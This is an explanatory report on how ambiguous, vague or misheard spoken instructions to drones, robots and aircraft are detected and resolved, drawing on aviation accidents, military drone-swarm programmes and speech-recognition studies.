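# Resolving ambiguous spoken and written instructions to autonomous systems in safety-critical work

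## What makes an instruction ambiguous to a machine?

A growing number of drones, robots and control programs take instructions in ordinary speech or writing instead of the button presses, joystick movements and menu choices that earlier machines used. The operator, who gives the instruction and is answerable for the task, says what should happen, and software works out the movements or settings needed. Developers are trying this in surgery, air traffic control, military operations and industrial inspection because an operator who speaks can keep watching the patient or the screen. But a sentence, unlike a button, often has several meanings, and a machine that acts on the wrong one in this kind of work can injure or kill someone.

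Resolving an ambiguous instruction means finding out which reading the operator meant before the machine acts. Sometimes the machine can tell from the surroundings, but sometimes it has to ask, and sometimes it should not act at all.

Suppose a supervisor of five drones at an industrial site says into a headset, "Drone three, inspect the tank by the gate and get close." There are two tanks by the gate, one for water and one for fuel, and a site rule keeps drones ten metres away from the fuel tank. The supervisor has seen a stain on the water tank and means that one. This example is invented but realistic. *A Hierarchical Agentic Framework for Autonomous Drone-Based Visual Inspection* (2025) describes drones that take tasks in plain language, such as locating and reading a pressure gauge. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and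 colleagues (2026) present a voice interface for a team of five drones in which "inspect" is one of thirteen permitted commands.

### From sound to movement

The system turns the supervisor's spoken instruction into the drone's flight in five stages: speech recognition, command extraction, grounding, planning and action. An error can occur at any stage.

Speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text, which may contain errors. In Ameri and colleagues' system, "drone three" can come out as "drone tree", which a later step corrects because a number has to follow the word "drone". Even a perfect transcript leaves out parts of the conversation that weren't spoken, such as the supervisor's glance towards the water tank.

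The next stage extracts an intent, meaning the kind of action wanted, and fills slots. A slot is a piece of information the command must carry, such as a callsign, an altitude or a target. *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces the idea to GUS, an early travel-planning program that stored a user's request as a collection of slots, each with a set of possible values. Ameri and colleagues reduce every command to four items: the intent, the drone or team addressed, any parameters, and a confidence figure between 0 and 1. The supervisor's sentence becomes the intent INSPECT, the addressee drone three, the parameter "tank by the gate", and a confidence figure.

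None of the scheme's thirteen intents means "approach", so the software could treat "get close" as a detail of the inspection, as a GOTO command to fly nearer, or as a ZOOM command that changes only the camera picture. These are quite different actions for a drone beside a fuel tank.

In recent systems, the extraction is usually done by a language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The developers write a prompt that lists the permitted intents and drone names, shows a few sample sentences with their correct records, and ends with the new transcript. The most likely continuation is a record for that transcript, which the software passes on. This approach handles phrasings that nobody programmed in advance. But if the transcript leaves something open, the model can still produce a complete-looking record by filling the gap with whatever its training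 and the prompt make probable. Developers have to build in an alternative, as Ameri and colleagues do with an UNKNOWN value that leads to a clarification.

Besides parsing what the user said, language models in these systems also plan missions and generate control commands (*When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects*, 2025). Designers choose how much to hand over to the model. Ameri and colleagues use it only for parsing and leave route and task allocation to conventional planning algorithms, whose output does not vary from run to run. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) let it do more. The operator writes a single sentence, such as a request to look over some houses because one may be burning, and the model plans a mission for several drones by writing short programs.

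Grounding matches the words in an instruction to particular objects, places and actions in the world. Until this step, "the tank by the gate" is only text, so the presence of two tanks makes no difference. Software that returns only the best match will pick one tank, perhaps the fuel tank because its centre is two metres nearer the gate. A safer design counts the matches. Ameri and colleagues' step-by-step procedure does this and starts a clarification when more than one candidate fits. However, the candidates it counts are drones, because the scheme stores places as parameters. A general rule in the same paper sends any command with several interpretations to clarification, but the system would first have to identify the second tank as a possible match.

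An outdated map can also hide an ambiguity. Sautenkov and colleagues ground instructions on an archival aerial map of the site. If the second tank was built after the image was taken, the phrase matches only one object on the map, which gives the system no reason to pause.

Planning turns the grounded command into a route, a height and a distance from the tank, so "close" has to become a number of metres. Planning can also introduce an error even when every earlier stage got the instruction right. In a prototype of Sautenkov and colleagues' system, where the language model wrote the code for routes and dispatch, one model silently rescaled the waypoint coordinates, which shifted every route. The researchers then changed the system so that the model called a fixed tool for the geometry.

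The last stage is action. *RACO* (2026), a study of inspection drones that follow written directions, describes two failures that fit the example closely. A drone may reach the right area but choose another object of the same kind, or it may stop just outside the region from which an inspection counts. In both cases the drone has reached roughly the right coordinates, so a log that records only arrival will show a success.

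### Ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty

The supervisor's sentence has more than one fault, and the faults need different remedies. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sun, Weber and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms to distinguish such faults.

In their scheme, an expression is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct interpretations, as in "Pick up the apple on the table" when the table holds several apples. Vagueness concerns concepts without a sharp boundary. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because nothing fixes when the table counts as thoroughly clean. Uncertainty is a state of incomplete knowledge. The instruction "Pick up the toy car from under the table" is clear, but if the car is out of view, the robot cannot establish whether it is there.

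One instruction can have all three faults. Sun and colleagues give the example "Bring me the small box from the other room later." Several boxes and several rooms may fit, "later" has no boundary, and people and obstacles will move unpredictably while the robot travels. In the drone instruction, "the tank by the gate" is ambiguous, "close" is vague, and it is uncertain whether a lorry is now parked beside the tank.

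The separation is useful because each kind of ambiguity has a different remedy. For the toy car, Sun and colleagues propose that the robot move and look. With two tanks, a better view only confirms that there are two, so the supervisor has to say which one. To interpret "close", the robot needs a distance, which the site could set once as a default.

Their paper is conceptual, built from dictionary definitions and worked examples, and some of its categories overlap. For instance, it treats vagueness that comes from a robot's limited knowledge as matching one form of uncertainty. Linguists draw these distinctions differently. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* treats both as kinds of interpretive uncertainty, whereas Sun and colleagues reserve "uncertainty" for missing knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) takes borderline cases as the hallmark of vagueness,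 so "bald" is vague and "bat" is ambiguous. The apples would not count as ambiguity by its strict standard. Similarly, "Jane's sister will come to visit" has one meaning even if Jane has three sisters and the sentence doesn't specify which one.

The strict standard is too narrow for a machine that must act. In *CATWAY*, a study of when a robot should act, ask or refuse, Derner (2026) calls an instruction ambiguous when it has several admissible readings that lead to different robot actions. The rest of this report uses that definition, so an instruction whose readings all lead to the same flight path does not count as ambiguous.

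Much of the research literature does not keep the terms apart. Sun and colleagues quote one author who introduces uncertainty as "also known as ambiguity", and the habit is easy to find elsewhere:

- Jiang, Zhou and Yang (2025), in *REI-Bench*, speak of "vagueness" when a word such as "it" could refer to several objects, which Sun and colleagues would call ambiguity.
- Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots*, file the word "slightly" under ambiguity, though its trouble is a missing boundary.
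- Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, count "the large chair" as ambiguous because a loose adjective can fit several chairs.
- Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025), in *AmbiK*, call an instruction ambiguous if any step of the resulting plan leaves a choice that could turn out badly, which takes in such matters as how fast to pour a sauce.

When researchers define ambiguity differently, their results can measure different things. Suppose two teams each report how often their software detects ambiguous instructions. One team tests it on scenes with two similar cups, and the other on instructions with words like "slightly". The first figure measures whether the software counts objects correctly and the second whether it spots a word that gives no exact amount, so neither figure predicts the other. The correct behaviour can differ as well. Ivanova and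 colleagues want a robot to ask whenever the missing information concerns a person's preferences, but to ask sparingly when common sense would supply it. A robot that asked about every gap would do well on a test made only of preferences and badly on theirs. They add that researchers have tested detection methods on different datasets, which makes the methods hard to compare even where the definitions agree.

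### Where the second reading comes from

Some instructions are ambiguous because a single word has more than one meaning. On an industrial site "tank" means a container, but to a drone team attached to an army unit it could also mean a combat vehicle. Davila and colleagues give the surgical example of "retract", which can mean holding tissue aside or drawing an instrument back.

An instruction can also be ambiguous because of its sentence structure, even when every word is clear. In "Inspect the tank by the gate", the phrase "by the gate" may specify which tank to inspect or where the drone should hover during the inspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, "John floated the boat between the rocks", where the last three words can describe which boat it was, where it floated or where it ended up. People rarely notice such alternatives because only one seems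 sensible, but software that lacks the same sense of what is sensible may select another.

The most common worry in robotics is which object the operator means. Two tanks may fit the same description, or a phrase like "the tank on the left" may refer to different tanks depending on the viewpoint. For example, a supervisor at the gate and a drone facing the gate would pick opposite tanks.

The action can also be unclear even when the object is clear. Ding and colleagues use the example "deal with the cup", which might mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. This kind of ambiguity is more dangerous with drones. Ameri and colleagues report that their system struggles with "stop what you are doing", which could mean SUSPEND (hover in place) or ABORT (end the mission and return or land). *CIRRA* (2026), a system for household robots, treats an action phrase as ambiguous unless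 it maps to exactly one of the robot's skills.

Finally, the operator may leave out a parameter. With five drones in the air, "Return to base" leaves unclear which one should return. "Put a bolt in tray 1", one of Derner's examples, omits the type of bolt, which matters in a workshop that stocks three. Some omissions concern personal taste, which a robot cannot determine by looking. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that is told "Hand me my favorite drink" when there are several drinks in front of it.

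Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the scene and the machine as well as the wording. The supervisor's phrase would be clear if the site had only one tank, and Ding and colleagues accordingly define ambiguity as a property of the instruction and the scene together. In *CLARA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) imagine someone telling a robot "he looks tired, can you help him?" in a room with a coffee machine. For a cooking robot, this is a clear request to make coffee. A massage robot would need more information before it started, and a cleaning robot cannot help.

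### Noise, and instructions that no question can repair

Noise is a different fault from ambiguity. The operator gives a clear instruction, but it arrives damaged because rotors or wind drown out part of it or because the recognition software handles the speaker's accent badly. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) still lists environmental noise and signal distortion among the significant challenges for voice-controlled drones. Sun and colleagues classify this kind of random noise as ambiguity caused by the environment. Keeping the two separate is more practical, because a damaged instruction may have only one reading. For example, one of the faults that Ameri and colleagues inject into their tests turns "Report" into "Abort", a well-formed command with a single meaning, so software that checks it for ambiguity will correctly find none. Having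 the operator repeat or confirm the instruction is one way to recover what was actually said.

Infeasible and unsafe instructions can look ambiguous, because the machine should not simply carry them out either. Derner defines an instruction as infeasible if it needs an object, a location or a capability that the robot lacks, and as unsafe if its literal reading breaks a safety rule or if it comes from someone without the authority to give it. "Drone three, measure the temperature of the tank wall" is infeasible for a drone that carries only an ordinary camera. "Drone three, hover one metre from the fuel tank" is clear but unsafe, because it breaks the site's ten-metre rule. An instruction that is both infeasible and unsafe counts as unsafe.

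Yeke and colleagues add faulty instructions that people give without noticing the fault. An instruction can contradict itself ("Give me the red wooden block without touching it") or assume something false, like a request to turn off a monitor that is already off. They group these cases with ambiguous ones under abstention, where the robot either asks or declines. That grouping is suitable for testing whether robots act too readily, but it is too coarse for deciding what the robot should do instead.

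A clarifying question, which asks the operator which reading of an instruction they meant, makes sense only if at least one reading is acceptable. Asking "which tank?" helps the supervisor, but asking "do you really want one metre from the fuel tank?" invites a yes. Derner counts asking about an unsafe instruction as an error because the robot may carry it out if the person insists. He says the robot should refuse both infeasible and unsafe instructions.

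The supervisor's sentence falls between these categories. If "close" means three metres, the safety rule allows the water-tank reading and forbids the fuel-tank reading. A drone that used the rule to choose between them would go to the water tank. In this example that would be correct, but only because the stain was there. If the supervisor had seen a leak on the fuel tank, the drone would have inspected the wrong tank.

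## Why do unclear instructions hold back machines in dangerous work?

People misunderstand instructions too, even when they are highly trained and their own lives are at stake. Aviation offers the best evidence, because investigators can compare the recorded words with what each crew did. Discussions of unclear language in aviation focus mostly on two crashes, Tenerife in 1977 and Avianca Flight 52 in 1990. Unclear wording contributed to both, along with other causes.

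### Tenerife and Avianca 52

On 27 March 1977, a bombing at the airport on Gran Canaria forced two Boeing 747s, KLM 4805 and Pan Am 1736, to divert to Tenerife. KLM 4805 later began its take-off while Pan Am 1736 was still taxiing along the same runway, according to *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121* by the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The collision killed 583 people.

The KLM crew had just received their departure clearance, which tells a crew what route to fly once airborne but does not give permission to take off. Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation (1978), in *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash*, concluded that the captain decided to take off as soon as he heard the clearance.

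His first officer then told the tower, "We are now at take-off." That could mean the aircraft was waiting in the take-off position or taking off. In the transcript kept by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the controller answers "O.K. ... Stand by for take-off, I will call you", which makes sense only if the aircraft is waiting. A squeal starts on the frequency 1.2 seconds into that answer and outlasts it, overlapping most of the order to wait but not the "O.K." Two radios transmitting at once can cause such a squeal, and Pan Am's crew was reporting at that moment that it was still on the runway.

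According to the transcript's timings, the KLM crew had released the brakes before the first officer said those words, so the ambiguous phrase can't have caused the take-off. But it did keep the controller from realising that the aircraft was moving, when an order to stop might still have helped.

According to the Spanish conclusions, the captain's actions were the fundamental cause. He took off without clearance, did not obey the order to stand by, and did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was still on the runway. When his flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft had left the runway, he said it had. A second statement of the cause, reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, puts more weight on language. In that version, KLM took off in the "absolute conviction" that it had clearance, after a misunderstanding that arose from ordinary terminology, and Pan Am was still on the runway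 because it had missed its turning. The two statements are compatible, since the first lists what the captain did and the second explains why he might have done it. How much he is to blame for ignoring "stand by" depends partly on how much of it he could hear through the squeal.

Avianca Flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Bogotá, ran out of fuel near New York on 25 January 1990, and 73 people died. The FAA's *Boeing 707-321B* recounts that bad weather kept the flight in holding patterns for 1 hour and 17 minutes. During the last hold, the crew reported that it could wait no more than five minutes and could no longer reach Boston, its alternate airport. The crew then had to abandon its first landing attempt.

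The captain reportedly told his first officer to "tell them we are in an emergency", according to Airport Technology's *Language Barriers Contribute to Air Accidents*, but the first officer told the controllers that they were running out of fuel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (1990) puts one such message at 21:24, about ten minutes before the crash.

The phrase "running out of fuel" was vague because it describes every aircraft in flight and doesn't mark the point at which a controller must clear the way. The meaning was obvious to the crew because they could see the cockpit gauges, but the controllers could not.

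The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's failure to manage the fuel and to communicate the emergency before the fuel ran out. It also cited the crew's failure to use an airline dispatch service, the FAA's inadequate management of traffic, and the lack of standard terms for low fuel. Board member Christopher Hart dissented on the last point. In the statement quoted in US Deadly Events' *1990 — Jan 25, Avianca #52 runs out of fuel and crashes*, he says that the pilots did not use the standard words that existed, "Mayday" and "Emergency".

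Hart was right about the words, but pilots may not use a word just because it is in the rulebook. *New Disclosure in Inquiry On Avianca Plane Crash* (1990) reports an Avianca captain's testimony that the company did not train crews to use specific words when asking for priority because of low fuel. "Mayday" also doesn't cover a crew that can still land safely if it isn't delayed further. In its recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB proposed a glossary that would cover both minimum and emergency fuel. Pilots now have the set phrases "minimum fuel", to warn that the aircraft can accept little or no further delay, and "Mayday fuel", to declare an emergency.

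### What each defence catches

Aviation deals with unclear instructions mainly through standard phraseology, a fixed set of words and sentence forms for operational messages. This works partly by reserving certain words for certain messages. *Final Report Collision between B747 KLM and B747 PAN AM* (Ministerio de Fomento, 1978) recommends keeping the phrase "take-off" out of departure clearances. A crew that hears the phrase only when it has permission to take off is much less likely to mistake a route clearance for that permission. Standard phraseology fails when a speaker under stress falls back on ordinary speech, as the Avianca crew did, or when a listener hears the right words and disregards them.

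A callsign addresses an instruction to one receiver. It also lets everyone else on the frequency know who the instruction is for, provided that everyone uses the same name. In the Tenerife transcript, Pan Am's crew calls itself "Clipper one seven three six", and the controller answers two seconds later with "Papa Alpha one seven three six". A KLM crew member listening had to know that both names meant the same aircraft. Even a correct callsign doesn't clarify the rest of the message.

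In a readback, the receiver repeats the instruction so the sender can catch errors. This works well for misheard numbers and names, as long as the sender listens to the reply. A missing readback can also be a warning. In the Tenerife transcript, KLM never acknowledges the order to stand by, and the tower turns to Pan Am without asking for an acknowledgement.

But a readback can repeat an ambiguity without resolving it. If the drone in the earlier example answered "Inspect the tank by the gate and get close", the supervisor would hear nothing wrong, and the drone could still be heading for the fuel tank. A readback also doesn't correct a sender's mistake, because the receiver repeats it.

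Nuclear plants use a stricter exchange called three-way communication. In *Safety starts and ends with clear communication*, Dalrymple describes a demonstration at Hunterston B, a plant in Scotland. One worker asks for the third switch from the right. The other counts along the row, puts a hand beside the switch and repeats the request. The second worker presses the switch only after the first says "Correct", and then reports having done so.

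The hand makes this stronger than a readback over the radio because the first worker can see which switch the second has chosen. This catches grounding errors, in which both workers use the same words but mean different objects. The procedure is slow, and it won't catch the mistake if the first worker wanted the fourth switch but miscounted. Dalrymple found it odd to watch, but suggests the oddness is useful because it signals to everyone present that different rules now apply.

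Armed forces also use phonetic alphabets and fixed formats for orders, and commanders state their intent, the purpose behind an order, to help troops interpret it when the wording is unclear. At Balaclava in 1854, the Light Brigade charged after the cavalry received an order to stop the enemy carrying away "the guns". The commander on the heights could see which guns he meant, but the cavalry in the valley could not, and it attacked a different battery. A cavalry officer who knew the aim was to save captured British guns might have questioned a charge at Russian ones.

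Most of these defences rely on a listener who knows the work well enough to notice when something is wrong. At Tenerife, the flight engineer noticed and asked about it. Software that fills in a command record will not detect such a problem unless its designers build in a check.

### Freestone's argument against natural language

Freestone (2026) argues that natural language is the wrong medium for commanding machines when the stakes are high. *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, an occasional paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, covers language models and agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks as well as write text. Freestone would let the army use them for summaries, translation and office work, but keep them out of battlefield decisions and autonomous operations.

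Freestone defines communication as a sender's attempt to control a receiver's behaviour without force. Bees from one hive share an interest in finding pollen, so their signals are honest and clear, whereas a cat that arches its back at a rival is exaggerating its size. Freestone argues that human speech tolerates ambiguity because it evolved for use with both friends and rivals. Speakers sometimes exploit this ambiguity, as in sarcasm. They also leave much unsaid because listeners can infer it from the surroundings, shared culture or earlier conversation.

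Speech is clearly ambiguous and depends on context. The evolutionary explanation is more speculative, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. People also speak ambiguously when they have the same interests and, like those on the radio at Tenerife, aren't trying to deceive anyone. They do so because it is quick, and Freestone grants that context lets speakers manage with a smaller set of common words.

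In a programming language, unlike in everyday English, each expression has one meaning, and the programmer has to spell everything out in advance. Freestone notes that in the 1960s many programmers expected that people would one day program computers in everyday English. According to the literature Freestone reviews, this did not happen firstly because English is ambiguous and secondly because its meaning depends on context.

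The contrast is sound but incomplete, because a command can have exactly one meaning and still be wrong. One example is the code that shifted the drone routes in Sautenkov and colleagues' prototype. Programming makes the sender responsible for being exact, and a supervisor who types the wrong tank number has still given an unambiguous command.

The history also supports a weaker conclusion than Freestone draws from it. According to one passage the paper quotes, programming is hard for novices because "the computer cannot infer from context or enter into a clarification dialog". That obstacle came from the computers as much as from English, and language models can now do both, though imperfectly.

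Freestone then argues that intent can be lost when an agent turns a loose sentence into something exact, as it must before it can act, for instance by writing code or filling in another program's required fields. The paper's example is a request for a flight to Melbourne "next Wednesday, some time around 7". "Next Wednesday" could mean either of two days, and "around 7" has no exact limits. Freestone expects this problem to last because "while the models will improve, the medium [natural language] will not".

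Some of the paper's remarks on the unreliability of agents are out of date, but this premise was meant to hold even for better models, and it partly does. A model with a current map and a record of the conversation will find fewer instructions ambiguous. But no map shows that the supervisor has seen a stain on the water tank, so the machine has to ask. The limit that Freestone describes therefore applies mainly to machines that must guess. The paper in effect accepts this by recommending, as a minimum safeguard, clarifying questions or a "back brief", in which the receiver restates in its own words what it is about to do. A back brief such as "Drone three will hover three metres from the fuel tank" would have exposed the error that a plain readback missed.

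Freestone's last and most ambitious premise is that language-prompted systems would remain unfit for high-stakes tasks even if they became as reliable as communication between people. One reason Freestone gives is that machines are not subject to the obligation, guilt and punishment, such as court-martial, that keep people honest. Another is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read. A language model receives both instructions and data as text, whereas a conventional program keeps them apart.

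The point about punishment is weak when the problem is ambiguity. Accountability discourages lies and carelessness, but it does little to prevent sincere misunderstandings. The crews at Tenerife and over Long Island had a stronger incentive to communicate well than any court could give them, and they still failed. The operator can also remain answerable for what the machine does, and Freestone suggests training personnel on that basis.

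Prompt injection is a better reason to hold machines to a higher standard than people, because an inspection drone that reads signs takes in text that nobody on its team wrote. However, an injected command may be clear, and the problem is then that its author had no authority to give it. Scale is another reason, though Freestone gives it little weight. If one model interprets orders for forty drones, a single misreading can send all forty to the wrong place, whereas forty pilots would probably not all make the same mistake.

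These reasons support a higher standard for machines, but they don't show that no machine could meet it. Showing that would require comparing machines with the alternative, such as a tired pilot steering by joystick, and Freestone gives error rates for neither. The paper also counts every moderate, major or catastrophic consequence as high stakes, which puts a damaged tank under the same rule as a strike on the wrong people. Its detailed recommendations are a little less absolute than its conclusion, because they allow agents to control other systems if strict permissions limit the agents and a human approves each action.

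### The Pentagon's bet on plain language

The US military is spending heavily on the view that people should direct machines in plain language. On 13 January 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, opened a contest worth up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would turn a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for a whole fleet of unmanned vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan heads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a co-sponsor of the contest. In the unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), he says that people should direct machines the way they already command, in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", rather than by clicking through menus.

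The practical case for voice control is that it could free soldiers' attention. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026), each drone currently needs at least one trained person to steer it through all but the simplest tasks. The Orchestrator would let one service member without special training direct a group. Troops in combat also want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on the danger, and most people talk faster than they type. A safer interface could get a soldier killed if it keeps them looking at a screen, and Freestone's paper does not account for that risk.

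The sample commands in the contest's guidance are less plain than the slogan. One, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", uses numbered vehicles and a named formation. Another, for vehicles to hold position unless a threat crosses "Line Bravo", relies on a line that someone must already have drawn on a map. People in the armed forces already command in a trained dialect, so "the way they already command" is at odds with "without special training". Commands in this dialect can still be ambiguous. "Threat" has no sharp boundary. Strachan, in *Team Players*, takes a further example from the Defense Innovation Unit, "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure", in which the meaning of "that" depends on where the speaker is looking.

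Strachan favours the idea but warns that language models fill gaps and make assumptions, while robots need exact tasks. Asking the commander would close some of those gaps, but enemy jamming or terrain may cut the radio link. The guidance requires software that keeps working when the link is lost and accurately shows what the operator can still reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". A machine that may lose contact has to resolve ambiguous instructions before it leaves, or have a rule for handling any ambiguity that turns up later.

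The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* describes a six-month competition with five phases. The later phases include finding targets and, finally, engaging them. Several defence officials wanted generative AI only to translate commands, not to control the drones' behaviour. OpenAI reportedly accepted such a role. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed people who said OpenAI's technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions for two competing defence companies, and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or choose targets.

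Confining the language model to translation prevents it from acting directly, but it still interprets the instruction. If it picks the wrong reading of "get close", every later component will carry out that reading exactly. The limit therefore reduces the number of things the model can do wrong without making a misreading less likely.

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI were reportedly working together on the entire Pentagon drone swarm project, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, although its proposal had succeeded.

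By December 2026 the contest had produced no public results. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), based on a Pentagon announcement of 19 November, reports that the programme has advanced and that results will follow when the contest ends, though it was already well past its original six months. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon plans for a new drone command, which could use such software, to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. The contest may have shown its sponsors how often the competing systems misread an order, but outsiders have no figures to test Donovan's view or Freestone's.

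### A smaller vocabulary

A restricted vocabulary, in which the operator may use only certain words and sentence forms, is a middle option between ordinary speech and programming. Freestone recommends structured prompts where they are practical, but acknowledges that a rigid format gives up the main attraction of a language model, which is that anyone can use it without learning a syntax.

The training takes longer than the size of the vocabulary suggests. Freestone notes that a programming language may have fewer than a hundred expressions, and that beginners struggle mainly with learning to state every part of a task explicitly. Avianca's crew had only one word to remember and still did not say it. A drone supervisor could memorise Ameri and colleagues' thirteen intents in an afternoon, but would need much longer to form the habit of always naming the drone, the object and the distance,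 even during a fire.

A fixed list of commands also fails in situations its designers did not foresee. For example, a supervisor may want to know whether smoke is coming from a pump or from the lorry behind it. If no permitted command fits, the supervisor has to break the request into several steps or take manual control, and both take time. Rejecting every sentence outside the list prevents some misreadings, but it is very frustrating for the supervisor in an emergency.

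Many designs, including Ameri and colleagues', try to avoid this by accepting instructions in any wording and converting them into a restricted set of commands. This reduces the training needed, but the conversion can still go wrong. The supervisor therefore needs to hear the resulting command in specific terms, such as "Drone three, fuel tank, three metres", before the drone moves.

Aviation's experience suggests an easier compromise: restrict only the words that matter most. Controllers and pilots talk fairly freely about the weather, but they restrict their use of the word "take-off". A drone team could do the same with the commands that are hardest to reverse or most easily confused. Two fixed words, one for hovering and one for ending the mission, would remove the doubt over "stop what you are doing" and would require a few minutes' training and regular drills.

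## How does noisy speech become a wrong command?

A reserved word like "take-off" protects nobody if the machine hears a different word and passes it on as a valid command.

Researchers usually measure these errors with the word error rate. They line up the software's transcript with what the person really said and count the words that the software substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I). Then they divide by the number of words spoken (N):

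$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the drone supervisor says these 14 words: "Um, okay, drone two, could you please report your current battery level for me." If the software transcribes only "drone two report battery", it has deleted ten words, for a word error rate of 10/14, or 71%, yet the command is intact. If it gets every word right except that it transcribes "report" as "abort", the rate is 1/14, or 7%, but a program that looks for an action word finds "abort", which ends the mission.

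Writing "too" for "two" also counts as one error in 14. The words sound identical, so only context can show which the supervisor meant. A person reading the transcript would hardly notice the slip, but a program searching for the drone's number won't find it.

In air traffic control, one missing digit can change a command. Park and Yang (2026), in *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation*, give the example of "turn left heading one five zero" with the "one" missing. Losing that one word out of six changes the heading by 100 degrees, from 150 to 50.

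### Why the software mishears

Noise is the most obvious cause of wrong commands. *A Virtual Simulation-Pilot Agent for Training of Air Traffic Controllers* (Zuluaga-Gomez, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) lists engines, wind and other controllers' voices among the sounds on air traffic recordings. Drones add rotor noise. Ameri and colleagues cite earlier work in which filtering out noise often distorted the speech too and made recognition worse.

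A radio can also lose words altogether when two people transmit at once, as probably happened at Tenerife. Recognition software cannot recover those words. Park and Yang cite the NTSB's finding that blocked transmissions kept critical instructions from getting through in full before the 2025 midair collision near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport.

Controllers and pilots also talk fast. Park and Yang's test recordings from the tower at Daytona Beach, Florida, contain 1,828 words in about nine minutes, or about 200 words a minute. The average transmission lasts less than four seconds, which leaves little context for guessing an unclear word.

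Accent matters because recognition software learns pronunciation from recordings, which include far more speech in some accents than in others. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) describes a team that trained a recogniser on about 11 hours of air traffic speech with Southeast Asian accents. The recogniser had a word error rate of 9.82% on such speech and outperformed versions trained on Western accents.

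Callsigns are especially prone to error. Zuluaga-Gomez and colleagues note that a callsign is normally three to eight words long and that one wrong word makes the whole callsign wrong. If software gets each word right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a six-word callsign fully right only about 74% of the time. When two similar callsigns are on the same frequency, a single wrong letter can produce the callsign of another real aircraft, leaving no visible error in the transcript. Speakers make this worse by shortening callsigns, for example from "hansa six lima yankee" to "six lima yankee".

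### Repairing a drone command

Ameri and colleagues tested whether a language model can correct some of these errors in their voice interface for five drones. They generated commands automatically and had a speech synthesiser read them in voices cloned from 14 recordings, which covered 11 accents. They made a clean and a noisy version of the audio. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, transcribed both, and a small language model running locally turned each transcript into a command record.

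The researchers also deliberately left out the drone's name with a probability of 15%, to imitate an overloaded operator, and turned a harmless command into a critical one with a probability of 5%.

In one configuration, the language model simply read the transcript. In the other, it had instructions to replace words that did not belong to any permitted command with permitted words that sound similar. For example, Whisper sometimes transcribed "show feed" as "Sophie", and the model could correct it. The model had to change as few words as possible and lower its stated confidence by at least 0.1 whenever it made a repair.

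The design then uses two confidence thresholds. The drone carries out a command if confidence is above the upper threshold. The system asks the operator to confirm the command if confidence is between the two, and to repeat it if confidence is below the lower one. Other rules override high confidence. The system rejects a command that the drone cannot currently perform, such as landing when it is already on the ground, and it always asks the operator to confirm critical commands such as ABORT. Ameri and colleagues treat the thresholds as settings and do not derive them from how serious each kind of error is.

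The repair improved every measure of accuracy:

| Correct in the command record | Noisy, no repair | Noisy, with repair | Clean, no repair | Clean, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 76.01% | 84.64% | 84.84% | 91.50% |
| Drone or team | 51.27% | 70.43% | 57.43% | 75.41% |
| Both | 42.47% | 62.85% | 50.56% | 70.48% |

Noise causes surprisingly little of the trouble. Removing it adds only about eight percentage points to the bottom row, with or without the repair. Half the commands came out wrong even in clean audio, largely because Whisper wrote "too" for "two" or "read" for "red". A programmer could fix many of those errors with a short list of substitutions. The study compares a language model that has repair rules with one that doesn't, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain required a language model.

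The repair helped every accent, by roughly 3 to 11 points in clean audio and by up to 15.8 points in noise (for a Jamaican voice). But most accents had only one voice. The two Indian-accented voices, a woman's and a man's, started at 70.7% and 60.5%, a gap as large as many of the gains. The study's differences between accents, and its finding that the repair helps women's voices more, may therefore reflect differences between individual speakers.

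### Is it dependable?

Ameri and colleagues call their system "dependable". Their main evidence is the catastrophic failure rate, the rate at which the system executes critical commands in error, such as an ABORT that nobody ordered. With the repair, this rate fell from 0.414 to 0.153 in noise and from 0.320 to 0.074 in clean audio. The reported rate at which the system interrupts to ask the operator rose from 0.091 to 0.135. Some increase is expected because every repair lowers the confidence figure and pushes more commands below the threshold for acting.

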